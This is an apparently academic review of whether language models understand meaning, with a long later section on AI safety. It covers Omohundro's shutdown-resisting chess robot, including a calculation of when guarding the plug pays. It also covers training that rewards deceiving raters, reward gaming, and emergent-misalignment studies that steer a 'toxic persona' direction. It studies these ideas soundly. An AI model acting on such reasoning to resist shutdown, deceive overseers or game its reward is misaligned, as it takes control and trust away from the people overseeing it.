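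"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychological biases. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. They also misjudged whether something was an example about 27.5% of the time, which the paper reports as 55% on a scale where guessing would score 100%. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't rhyme.

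A model might do badly because its idea of a concept is stable but slightly wrong, or because its ideas about the concept conflict. To separate these possibilities, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate conversation whether it was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 2%. But DeepSeek-R1 failed 52% of the editing tasks, so a model can use concepts badly even if it rarely contradicts itself.

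People might not do much better. The study compared models with people only informally, by giving examples of mistakes that someone who understood the concept wouldn't make. Plenty of people can define a Shakespearean sonnet but would struggle to write one in iambic pentameter. Rhyme also depends on sound, and a text-only model is not trained on audio, so some failures might come from missing information about pronunciation.

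Asking for a definition might also be too easy a test. When the researchers also required models to classify some examples correctly, the models that passed did only modestly better on further examples. That supports their view that tests designed for people can mislead when applied to models. The rates are for models from 2024 and early 2025, so they shouldn't be taken as estimates for the leading systems of late 2026.

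### Getting easy questions right every time

Newer models do much better on elementary questions but still make mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question is how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, so researchers can check whether a model that solves one also solves the others.

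The five best models got between 96% and 98% of questions right on a single try. When they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 86%. With four tries, they could solve every family at least once. Their errors therefore came mostly from applying an ability inconsistently rather than from lacking it.

Some of this drop would be expected even from a careful person who made mistakes at random. Someone who gets each question right 97% of the time would get four in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). A fall from 97% to 86% is therefore not, by itself, evidence of an unusual kind of mind. The gap was much larger for some of the weaker models, reaching 80 percentage points for the worst.

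Kelly and colleagues also designed the exam to expose weaknesses, building each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in four attempts. An older test, Humanity's Last Exam, went further. According to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026), its designers rejected any question that the leading models could answer, and GPT-4o scored 2.7% when the test came out in early 2025. Scores on such tests help developers find faults, but they don't measure how often a model fails in ordinary use.

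Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam. A model that miscounts steaming mugs may know what "steam" means but fail to detect it in the picture. These errors matter to anyone who wants to use the model, but they are weak evidence about whether it understands words.

### Would people fail the same tests?

People also contradict themselves, forget things they know and make absurd mistakes. In *Going Whole Hog*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that if such lapses don't show that people lack minds, they don't show that language models do either. They consider three ways a critic might respond.

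*Models make too many mistakes.* In one experiment, researchers trained models on facts stated in one direction and tested them in the other. GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother 79% of the time, but given her name, it could name her son only 33% of the time. Cappelen and Dever reply that people also find it easier to recall a fact in one direction, and that a standard that excludes models should not also exclude eight-year-old children. They accept that a system could plausibly perform too badly to be reasonably credited with an ability.

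*Models make mistakes that are too bizarre.* If someone says that the capital of Missouri is St. Louis, we assume they understood the question, which we don't if they answer "grilled cheese sandwiches". But a child who answers that he flew in a helicopter yesterday is capable of understanding the question and is just thinking about something else.

*Models fail at easy tasks.* In a well-known puzzle, a farmer has to take a fox, a chicken and some grain across a river in a boat that holds only one of them. When Cappelen and Dever changed the puzzle so that everything fitted in the boat, ChatGPT still gave the original solution, with several unnecessary trips. When they told it to read the puzzle carefully, it put everything in the boat. They compare it to a student who answers the question he expected. They also point out that people see a hollow mask as a normal face because human vision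 developed in a world where faces stick out. Which cases a model treats as normal may similarly depend on its training.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a single silly mistake settles the matter. It is less convincing against tests that compare models with people, where the evidence is mixed. Models and people share some errors. For example, people are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they already believe its conclusion, and Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which language models did the same.

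Models also make errors that people don't. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gave models and three people 85 visual problems, such as counting tangled loops. The people averaged 96.1%, while the best model, GPT-5.5, got 10.6%. *CogGym* (2026) compares models with people on published psychology experiments. New groups of people matched the original participants' judgments more closely (R² of 0.84) than Gemini 3.1 Pro did (0.62), and the models' judgments were more confident and less varied than people's.

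The visual test shows a lack of ability, but the psychology comparison measures only similarity to people. A model could understand a situation and still judge it differently from most people. To test whether models are more likely than people to define a concept and then misapply it, researchers would need to give people the same tasks under the same conditions.

### Understanding by degrees

An alternative is to look at how a model produces its answers. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) start from the view that understanding means grasping connections. They distinguish three levels of understanding, each with its own kind of evidence inside the network.

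At the level of *conceptual understanding*, a model connects different descriptions of the same thing. Researchers at Anthropic found a direction in the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When they raised the direction's activation to ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. This is evidence that the model uses the direction to produce its answers.

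A system has *state-of-the-world understanding* when the connections between its concepts match the facts. For instance, knowing that Marie Curie was a physicist requires a link between a representation of Curie and one of physicists. In a network, learned weights can provide that link by making one representation activate the other. Beckmann and Queloz also apply the term to networks that update their representation of a changing situation, as the Othello network does with its board.

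*Principled understanding* replaces a collection of facts with a rule that generates them. A network learning to add could memorise every sum in its training data, or it could develop a compact procedure that also works for new sums. Some small networks switch from memorising to using such a procedure. For a long time they appear only to memorise, then they suddenly start getting new cases right. Their internal complexity usually falls at the same time, which is hard to explain if they are just storing more examples.

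Beckmann and Queloz think a model may use a general rule for one task and a crude shortcut for another, or both at once, so it has no single level of understanding. Millière and Buckner describe evidence that language models can form a general mechanism for judging syllogisms, which other parts of the network override when the conclusion conflicts with what the model has learned about the world. A similar mixture might explain why a model can define a concept well but apply it badly, though Mancoridis and colleagues didn't examine the networks to check.

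This approach replaces "Do language models understand?" with a question that researchers can investigate for each task. Its weakness is that it depends on its starting definition of understanding. Someone who thinks understanding also requires experience, or an intention to communicate, can accept every finding and still deny that the model understands.

Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer suggested in 2023 that language models might have a different kind of understanding from people. People have limited memories and rely on compact concepts and ideas of cause and effect, whereas a model can store vast numbers of statistical relationships. Beckmann and Queloz's evidence fits only part of this contrast, because networks can also develop compact rules. But the way models combine these rules with many shortcuts seems unlike human thought.

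### Beliefs and intentions

Cappelen and Dever reject the idea that we must look inside a model to find out whether it has a mind. We don't examine people's brains before deciding that they understood a question. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. ChatGPT understands and answers questions, as anyone who uses it can observe.
2. Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean.
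3. Anything that reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about it, and anything that knows something also believes it.
4. Answering is an action, and anything that acts has intentions and goals.
5. So ChatGPT knows and believes things, and has intentions and goals.

They treat the answers as evidence of a mind, without claiming that answering questions is the same as having one. A knife in someone's hand beside a body is evidence of murder. The person could be innocent, but that possibility alone doesn't make the evidence weak. Searle's room and Bender and Koller's octopus show at most that something without a mind could give good answers. A sceptic still has to identify what else a mind needs and show that models lack it.

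The first step is the weak point, because the sceptic agrees that ChatGPT produces suitable replies but doubts that anyone has *observed* it understanding. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* argues that people's judgments about chatbots reflect a tendency to treat them as human. Cappelen and Dever themselves deny that ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could do what ChatGPT does, because its method was narrow and inflexible. That seems right, but it means an observer needs more than a first impression to judge a system. They need to know how it handles a wide range of cases, and perhaps something about how it works.

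Their argument also makes it hard to accept only part of the conclusion. They consider someone who agrees that a model answered a question about the capital of Spain but denies that it knows the capital. If the model doesn't know, they ask, why does it keep getting such questions right? One possible answer is that it has states that function like human knowledge in some ways but not others. For example, they might guide answers in one conversation but change when somebody rewords the question.

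The philosopher David Chalmers allows for such partial cases in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He wants researchers to identify a system's *propositional attitudes*, states such as believing that it is raining or wishing that it weren't. The Decoder's *Philosopher David Chalmers* illustrates why finding concepts isn't enough. A researcher who detects the concept of war in a model's activations doesn't yet know whether the model believes that a war is happening, is trying to start one, or is only reading about one.

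Chalmers proposes a "thought log" that would record these attitudes over time. For a chess program, it might list the goal of winning, an 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. A complete log is impossible because a system could have infinitely many attitudes, but researchers could record the ones active at a given moment. Chalmers leaves room for states that resemble beliefs or desires without matching the human versions in every way. (A belief about what will happen is also different from a motive to make it happen.)

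Researchers are still a long way from being able to log a model's beliefs reliably. Millière and Buckner describe four conditions, proposed by Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, for counting an inner state as something like a belief. The state should generally track the truth, fit logically with the model's other states, be readable in the same way across different subjects, and guide what the model says. Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes meant to detect whether a model takes a statement to be true, and the probes did worse than chance on negated versions of the statements. A probe trained on sentences like "Paris is in France" may have learned to detect simple, positive sentences instead of belief. The probes' failure leaves open whether the models have beliefs.

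### Models as cultural technologies

The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues think it is a mistake to look for a mind in a language model. They compare models with writing, printing and libraries, which let people use what others have found out but do not understand anything themselves. On this view, a model can be very useful and change society, as printing did, without having beliefs or intentions.

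Their main reason is that imitating differs from discovering. Children learn about cause and effect by trying things and watching the results, while a text-trained model learns from what people have written. In a 2023 paper, Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik asked children, adults and language models how to draw a circle without a compass. The choices included a ruler, which people associate with compasses, and a teapot with a round base, which would work. Children and adults chose the useful object more often than the models did.

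The mathematical discoveries of 2026 are hard to reconcile with a strong version of this view, because a library doesn't disprove conjectures. Its supporters could reply that the models didn't make these discoveries by imitation alone. Training on problems with checkable answers lets a model try something and learn whether it worked, which is much closer to how Gopnik thinks children learn. That reply preserves the distinction between imitation and discovery, but it is inconsistent with the claim that present systems only imitate.

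### Bodies and experience

Some people think that understanding requires a body or conscious experience. The requirement of a body is partly about behaviour, which we can test by seeing whether a robot finds the ice in a freezer and carries it without letting it melt. As for experience, it is hard to see why lacking one particular sensation should prevent understanding in general. Cappelen and Dever point out that someone who could never feel hunger would still be a person. But a text-only model lacks every sensation, so their example doesn't settle whether such a model can understand.

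Philosophers disagree even about what kind of evidence would show that a machine has experiences. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, argues that to be conscious a system needs only an input-output architecture comparable to a human brain's, whatever its internal structure. Others hold that consciousness depends on the biology of living things, in which case no language model could have it, however well it talked. A model's own reports won't settle the disagreement, because it has learned from many people's descriptions of what ice feels like and could produce the same descriptions whether or not it had ever felt anything.

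## Whether a grasp of meaning could turn a narrow aim into general motives

A system can work out why ice melts without caring whether it does. But some AI safety researchers think understanding could turn a narrow aim into broad ones, because a system that understands its situation can work out what would stop it from succeeding. The best-known version of this argument is about a chess-playing robot.

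### The chess robot

Omohundro (2008) argued that unless its designers took great care, a chess-playing robot would resist attempts to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Nobody would have to program these tendencies. As Omohundro (2009) explains in *AGI-08 Talk*, a robot that is off plays no more games, so letting someone turn it off is a very bad choice by the robot's own standard. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that nothing in a simple chess-playing aim counts against murder.

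Suppose the robot values winning its next game at 1 and any other result at 0. It has a 0.6 chance of winning if it stays on and no chance if it is off. If its owner will unplug it with probability s, doing nothing has an expected value of 0.6(1 − s). Guarding the plug always works, but it distracts the robot and lowers its chance of winning by c. Guarding therefore has an expected value of 0.6 − c, which is higher whenever

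c < 0.6s

If the owner has a 50% chance of pulling the plug, the robot should accept a reduction of up to 0.3 in its chance of winning to guard it. If the chance is only 1%, it should accept a reduction of at most 0.006. The incentive also depends on the robot's exact aim. If its aim is for its club to win, and the owner wants to replace it with a robot that has a 0.7 chance of winning, it should let the owner unplug it.

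Applied to AI systems in general, the argument runs like this:

1. Developers train a system on a narrow objective.
2. In learning to do well, the system comes to represent much of the wider world, including itself and the people who can switch it off.
3. It has an aim that concerns something it represents, and it chooses actions by their expected effect on that aim.
4. Some means help with almost any such aim, including staying on, keeping the aim unchanged and gaining resources.
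5. So the system will tend to pursue those means across many unrelated tasks.

The aim can stay as narrow as it was, because only the means become general. Philosophers call what an agent pursues for its own sake a *final* goal, and what it pursues as a means an *instrumental* goal. The robot's motive to stay on is instrumental, so it disappears when staying on no longer helps, for example, when a better player is ready to take over.

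### Representing the switch

An ordinary chess program doesn't get past the second step. Its states are board positions and its actions are legal moves. If two games reach the same position, but in one the owner is reaching to unplug the computer, the program has the same input in both. It therefore calculates the same values and chooses its move in the same way. A faster computer wouldn't change this, because nothing in the calculation represents the plug.

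*The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018) is a blog post from Responsible Intelligent Systems, a Utrecht research project. Its main objection to Omohundro is that a program's goals have meaning only within the search space its designers defined, so tactics outside that space can't arise. The post accepts that a program with a wider search space might find such tactics, but argues that assuming such a program begs the question.

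That is a good objection to worries about chess programs, but it is much weaker against language models, because the text they learn from describes switches, power supplies, owners and plans for outwitting owners. Nobody has to add these to a search space by hand. The probes described earlier found information about places, dates and impossible events in such models, so it would be surprising if the models could not also represent shutdown.

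A general motive to keep running would require much understanding. An engineer might say she will pull the plug, or someone might write in an email that the company won't renew its contract with the data centre, or that users will move to a newer model in March. These messages have few words in common, and a system has to infer that each probably means it will stop running. Drawing such inferences is a large part of grasping the conceptual role of "shut down".

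A system could understand none of this and still have a habit that keeps it running, much as bacteria swim away from some poisons. Training could produce such a habit if the versions that had it scored better. But the habit would probably fail when the threat took an unfamiliar form. A motive that has to work across unrelated situations, including new ones, therefore requires a grasp of meaning, at least in the sense of conceptual role.

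The system also has to connect what it understands to itself. It might represent that a certain server will shut down on Friday but have no internal state marking that server as the one it runs on. Developers often supply part of this link by telling a chatbot which model it is. Whether the model's inner states refer to the server in the philosopher's sense matters less here, because if the model can run commands, a command that disables a shutdown program will work either way.

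### Searle on motives

John Searle rejected the argument at the third step, because he didn't think computers could have aims of their own. In his 2014 review of *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of AI far more intelligent than humans, he wrote that such machines have "literally speaking, no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency" (quoted in Hibbard, 2014, *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*). Searle accepted that a person could program robots to kill. But he thought machines could not set out to kill people for reasons of their own, because that would take real motives, which require consciousness.

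Searle's example was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Kasparov had to be conscious that he was playing chess and that, say, a knight was threatening his queen. Deep Blue was conscious of nothing, so in Searle's view it didn't literally play chess.

The mathematician Olle Häggström replies that the danger doesn't depend on consciousness. In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, Häggström points out that Searle accepted that a program could in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain. Such a program would contain structures that function like desires. Häggström calls these "z-desires", after philosophical zombies, which behave like people but have no experiences.

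Chess programs already have something similar. A program can adjust how it values positions by playing many fast games against itself. It may come to assign a high value to having both rooks on the same file (a column of the board), and will then tend to move them there, although no programmer told it to. Calling this only a z-desire doesn't help the program's opponent, who still faces the same moves.

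*Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), published by MIRI, an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, makes the same point with an example. Someone trapped on a life-size chessboard while Deep Blue moved a robotic knight towards them would care about which outcomes the computer tends to bring about, not whether it meets the definition of a chess player. Bostrom had also said in a footnote that his argument made no assumption about whether machines could have "true intentionality", meaning thoughts that are really about something.

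This answers Searle as far as behaviour is concerned. If a motive is a standing disposition to bring about some kind of outcome, a system can have one without being conscious, and people have reason to worry about what it does. But the rook example supports less than Häggström wants, because the subgoal the program acquires, though nobody gave it, is still about squares on a board. The program would need some representation of its owner to form a subgoal about its owner.

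### Predicting an agent and being one

A language model is in almost the opposite position from a chess program. It may represent owners and switches quite well, but it is unclear what aim it has, if any.

During pretraining, the text already exists, so the network's outputs can't change which token comes next, and gradient descent never rewards it for making the world easier to predict. A chess robot's moves, by contrast, affect whether it wins. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung cites Patrick Butlin's claim that systems trained purely by supervised learning (learning to match given answers) can't have goals at all. Next-token prediction closely resembles that kind of training.

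But the people who wrote the text did have goals. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that a model can infer what kind of agent is likely to have produced a text, including the agent's beliefs and goals. Suppose a landlord is writing to a tenant. His next paragraph may list the rules she has broken if he wants her to leave, or offer to repair the boiler if he wants her to stay. A model that infers which he wants will predict the paragraph better. According to Andreas, a model's representations of these beliefs and goals can influence the text it generates in the same way that people's intentions influence what they write.

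But a model can predict the landlord's letter without wanting the tenant to leave. Given the start of her reply, it can argue her side just as readily. It could also continue the chess robot's diary with a plan to hide the plug, and then the owner's diary with a plan to find it. A motive has to persist from one task to the next, but the goals the model represents change with the document.

A grasp of meaning isn't sufficient for general motives, mainly because a system could know everything an agent might do to avoid shutdown and still have no disposition to do any of it.

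The AI researcher Murray Shanahan and his colleagues explain chatbots' apparent motives along these lines. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) argues that a model prompted with human-like dialogue may well play a human character with an instinct for survival. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) adds that we should think of the model as playing a range of possible characters that fit the conversation so far, rather than a single character fixed at the start. Chance affects which of them emerges, so a chatbot that pleads for its life once might calmly accept shutdown when someone runs the same conversation again.

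The 2023 paper is mainly about base models, and it says it is unclear how fine-tuning affects this account. It cites an experiment in which some training on human feedback made models *more* likely to express a desire for self-preservation. It still recommends treating such statements as role-play, which seems right as a warning against assuming that they report real motives.

But developers use post-training to make a model play much the same character, a helpful assistant, in every conversation. The more consistently it plays a role, the harder the role is to distinguish from a lasting disposition. If the character opposes shutdown and the model can run commands, any commands it runs to avoid shutdown will have the same effects whether or not the desire is real. Andreas himself suggests that language models can be building blocks for systems that act intentionally.

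### Which aim training produces

Post-training can reward a model for the effects of what it does, such as a good rating or a program that passes its tests. That makes post-training a more plausible source of aims than training to predict text, but the reward doesn't determine which aim the model acquires.

Omohundro gives the example of a chess robot that keeps an internal count of the games it has won. A robot that aims to maximize this count can stop playing chess and just increase the number, which would achieve nothing for a robot that aims to win actual games. As long as winning is the only way to raise the count, the two robots will behave identically. A robot needs some grasp of the difference between the count and the games before it can have the aim its designers intended, but grasping the difference doesn't guarantee that aim.

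Two AI safety researchers, Richard Ngo and Paul Christiano, had a similar disagreement before ChatGPT's release. Christiano had described a future in which systems with easily measured goals gradually displace human judgment. One worry is that a police system meant to reduce crime would reduce *reported* crime instead. Ngo doubted that a narrow system could do much of this. He argued that the system would need broad knowledge and long-term plans to hide crime from surveys and public scrutiny for years, so it would be a general agent with a bad aim. He also thought that a system that understood so much would be easier to train towards vague goals, since people can follow vague instructions in unfamiliar situations after very few examples.

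Christiano answered that he had meant only the goals in his scenario were narrow, in the sense that they were easy to measure. The systems that pursued them knew a lot about the world and could adapt their plans. He also broadly agreed that reasoning which doesn't steer the future towards particular outcomes isn't the worry.

They still disagreed about which aim such a system would learn. Ngo thought "do what the person says" was the more natural result, because a system receives instructions from the start of this kind of training, when it may have no concept of a reward and isn't yet good at fooling anyone. Christiano thought the system might instead learn "do what the person would rate highly". This aim scores better whenever the system can deceive the person, and careful checks might not reveal the difference. He put the chance that people could get a good result, if they really tried,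 at between 25% and 75%.

Both of them relied on intuitions about which aims are natural for a network to learn, and both acknowledged that this idea needed more work. But their exchange clarifies what "narrow" means in the argument. Omohundro's reasoning applies to a system that understands a great deal, even if its developers scored it on something simple, and has little force when the system's understanding is itself narrow.

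### Whether a general intelligence would keep a narrow aim

If a system understands enough to think about its owner and its plug, it may also be able to think about whether winning at chess is worthwhile. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for extinction risk overlooks this possibility. They reconstruct that case from two premises. One is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The other is Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

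In their view, the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. Escaping human control requires *general* intelligence, which includes the ability to step back from a task and ask what matters. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at achieving a given goal. They compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, with an army general, who may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war.

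A chess robot that realises it can't win while it is off is already thinking about more than the moves on the board. A person who thinks beyond the game might let a child win, because the point was for both of them to enjoy it. Müller and Cannon note that the standard argument allows a superhuman Go program to think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off," but seems to rule out the thought that some things are more important than winning at Go. They see no good reason to allow the first kind of thought and exclude the second.

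Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the program could consider every thought on the list but would judge each one by its current aim. Suppose the chess robot considers replacing its aim of winning with the aim of entertaining the child. It still aims to win, so it judges the proposal by its effect on winning. If the new aim would lower its chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.1, it will keep the old one. Omohundro gives a similar reason for expecting AI systems to protect their aims. If someone gave a book-loving agent the aim of burning books, it would work against its original goal.

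The same reasoning can occasionally favour a change of aim. Häggström imagines an AI whose only aim is to make paperclips, and a stronger AI that orders it to care about ecosystems instead. If the paperclip AI refuses, the stronger AI will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If it obeys, it gets a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips that the stronger AI promises to maintain. Rewriting its aim leads to more paperclips, so it obeys.

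Häggström's reply shows that a system can combine a broad understanding with a narrow aim without contradiction. This answers the charge that the standard argument must use "intelligence" in two senses. But he starts with a system that judges everything by one stable final goal, and he acknowledges some circularity in assuming that such goals are possible. He also leaves open whether people have final goals. Pretraining doesn't give a language model an explicit goal of this kind, and post-training might leave it with several loosely connected dispositions. If so, reflection could change which of them prevails.

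### Understanding that changes the aim

In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) argues that learning about the world can change even a final goal. An agent understands its goal through its concepts, and those concepts change as it learns. The paperclip AI, for example, would have to decide whether a piece of bent wire still counts as a paperclip when there is no paper left and nobody to use it.

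A more technical definition wouldn't solve the problem, because technical terms depend on scientific theories. Chemists once explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, which doesn't exist. If someone from that period had asked us to collect as much phlogiston as possible, we would have to decide whether to give up or work out what they would have wanted if they had known modern chemistry. Totschnig concludes that we can't predict how a system that keeps learning will eventually interpret its goal.

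This is persuasive, and it follows naturally if conceptual role is part of meaning. But a better understanding of an aim can also make the aim more dangerous. Suppose the chess robot learns that a player who doesn't turn up forfeits the game. If it counts a forfeit as a win, locking its opponent out of the hall becomes a way to win.

Totschnig also argues that a general AI would understand what goals are. It would know that a goal has authority only if some value supports it, so it wouldn't pursue just any goal people gave it. Totschnig considers this good news because we needn't fear an AI that turns the universe into paperclips, and bad news because we can't expect one that reliably serves us.

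Dung's paper suggests a reply, although it mainly responds to others, including Müller and Cannon. Dung argues that one can understand morality without being moved by it. An *amoralist* might write excellent ethics papers and give others sound moral advice, yet feel no inclination to follow it. Similarly, an AI might know exactly which values people use to justify their goals and be indifferent to all of them.

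Strong internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has some motivation to do it. Even if they are right, this doesn't guarantee that an AI with a perfect understanding of ethics would want to behave well. Dung points out that strong internalists deal with amoralists by denying that they make genuine moral judgments. They would say the same about an AI that announced that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, but the AI would be no less dangerous for that.

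The philosopher Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to relevant facts and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other, and he cites evidence from the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If so, systems that become generally intelligent might usually acquire some moral sensitivity on the way. Dung thinks that this still confuses an ability with a goal. To undermine the orthogonality thesis, someone would have to show that a system needs particular goals to learn particular abilities.

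Current methods give some evidence against such a requirement. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a system for results and adjust it to earn more reward. They can train systems this way to do well by almost any standard, including foolish ones. For instance, some systems trained on video games learned to circle and collect points instead of playing properly. Dung leaves open whether the same would hold for a system that could handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks, or for systems trained in other ways.

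That last question matters because language models acquire much of their knowledge by predicting text, before developers reward them for results. Developers can fine-tune one copy of a base model to accept shutdown and another to resist it, though both copies start with the same grasp of words such as "switch" and "owner".

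## How narrow training changes behaviour in general

Fine-tuning can also change dispositions that the developers did not mean to change. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with Python code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. Some of its answers praised dictators, recommended crimes or called for AI to enslave humans. They named this *emergent misalignment*, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples.

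### The same code for a different purpose

Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for both alignment (roughly, how well it fitted human values) and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48. The lower rate is the better guide to how far the behaviour spread, because Betley and colleagues had registered those 48 questions in advance.

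They also trained a model on the same flawed code, but with the user explaining that the code was for a course on computer security. The broad misalignment largely disappeared.

If the model had learned only from the characters in the code, the two versions should have had much the same effect. The versions differ in how the assistant treats the user. In the first it betrays someone who wanted working software, and in the second it gives a teacher what she asked for. The control therefore suggests that the effect of training depends on what the examples mean, in the sense of communicative intent, as well as on the code itself.

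That conclusion is tentative, because the requests contain different words, and a network might react to a word like "course" without representing anybody's purpose. The contrast may also depend on the model. When Nadaf repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B, a much smaller model, the copies trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the copies trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. A finer measure did show the expected difference. Nadaf calculated how the first step of training would change the probabilities of harmful and harmless answers, and in 69% of groups of prompts the insecure version favoured harmful answers more than the educational version did. But this difference was only about 7% as large as the shift that the two versions shared.

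### What flawed code reveals about its author

The leading explanation is that the model uses the training examples as evidence about who wrote them. Inferring what kind of programmer wrote some code helps it predict the code, just as inferring what a landlord wants helps it predict his letter.

Suppose a model initially assigns a 99% probability to the writer being a helpful programmer and 1% to the writer being someone willing to deceive the user. Helpful programmers leave an unmentioned flaw in 1% of their programs, and deceivers in 50%. One flawed program raises the probability that the writer is a deceiver to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. If the user asked for flawed code to show a class, either writer would have supplied it, so the probability stays at 1%.

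When a model is trained on flawed code, gradient descent strengthens whatever inner states made that code more probable. If one of those states represents a speaker who is willing to harm the user, and the model also uses that state when it answers questions about money or history, strengthening it will change its answers on those subjects too.

Nadaf contrasts this with an explanation that doesn't involve authors. The weights that help a network write insecure code may also serve unrelated purposes, so changing them for one task disturbs the others. The broad change in behaviour would then be a by-product of training. If the first explanation is right, the model already has a trait that links the tasks before anyone fine-tunes it, and researchers should be able to find that trait.

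### Finding the persona inside the network

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for such a trait in GPT-4o. They first wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight more subjects, such as health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned copies of the model on wrong answers. Each subject's wrong answers produced broad misalignment. When asked for quick ways to make money, the copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

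The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning and added each one to the original model's activations. The feature with the strongest effect responded, in ordinary text, mostly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. Several of the other nine most effective features related to sarcasm or satire.

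They also got the effect without showing a model any bad answers. They rewarded o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning, whenever a grader judged its advice wrong. A reward is a single number, so it contains far less information about how a malicious speaker talks than a page of text does. The model still became broadly misaligned, and in its written reasoning it sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy persona". That is hard to explain unless something like the persona was already in the model for the reward to strengthen.

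Nadaf went further by identifying the trait before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B the same response twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Only the instruction differed, so the difference in activations reflects how the model represents the speaker. Nadaf did this in four subjects, including code, and kept the four main directions of difference in each. The sets of directions from different subjects overlapped 657 times as much as random directions would.

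To remove these directions from the model's activations h, Nadaf calculated

h′ = h − VVᵀh

where the columns of V are perpendicular directions of length one that together span the persona subspace. The subtraction leaves everything outside the subspace as it was. Nadaf applied it throughout a fine-tuning run on bad advice, and in a separate experiment added the subspace to a model that had received no such training.

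| What Nadaf changed | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Removed the subspace from activations during fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.7% with no removal |
| Removed a random subspace of the same size | 27.5% | 27.7% with no removal |
| Removed the subspace from the gradients during fine-tuning | 26.6% | 26.7% with no removal |
| Added the subspace to the untouched model | up to 45.4% | 0.0% with nothing added |

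In the last experiment, misalignment rose steadily as more of the vector was added, and a random vector of the same length had no effect. This is good evidence that the original model already contained a trait that could make it harmful on many subjects.

The first row is weaker evidence than it seems, because removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was being trained on, so there was nothing to generalise. The model's score for following the training data fell from 0.902 to zero. Nadaf points out that the narrow and broad scores come from the same alignment scale, so they would move together to some extent anyway. Even so, the experiment doesn't show that the broad behaviour can be prevented while the narrow behaviour stays.

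Gradients determine how training changes the weights. Removing the subspace from them stopped certain weights from changing along those directions, but made no difference to the misalignment. The subspace therefore shows where the trait appears in the activations, but not which weight changes produce it. (The comparison isn't exact, because Nadaf trained seven kinds of weight matrix in the activation experiment and only two in the gradient experiment.) Removing the subspace from the activations of an already misaligned model eliminated only about 36% of the misalignment, so after training the behaviour may also depend on activity outside the subspace. All of these results come from one model.

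### Why the lesson spreads

Even if a model has a trait that covers every subject, training could have taught it something narrower, such as giving bad advice only about money. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo and colleagues, 2026) compared the general and narrow solutions and found the general one easier to learn. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), Soligo and colleagues based this finding on how efficient and stable each solution was. A solution is efficient if a small change to the weights lowers the loss a lot, and stable if small disturbances to the weights don't undo the gain.

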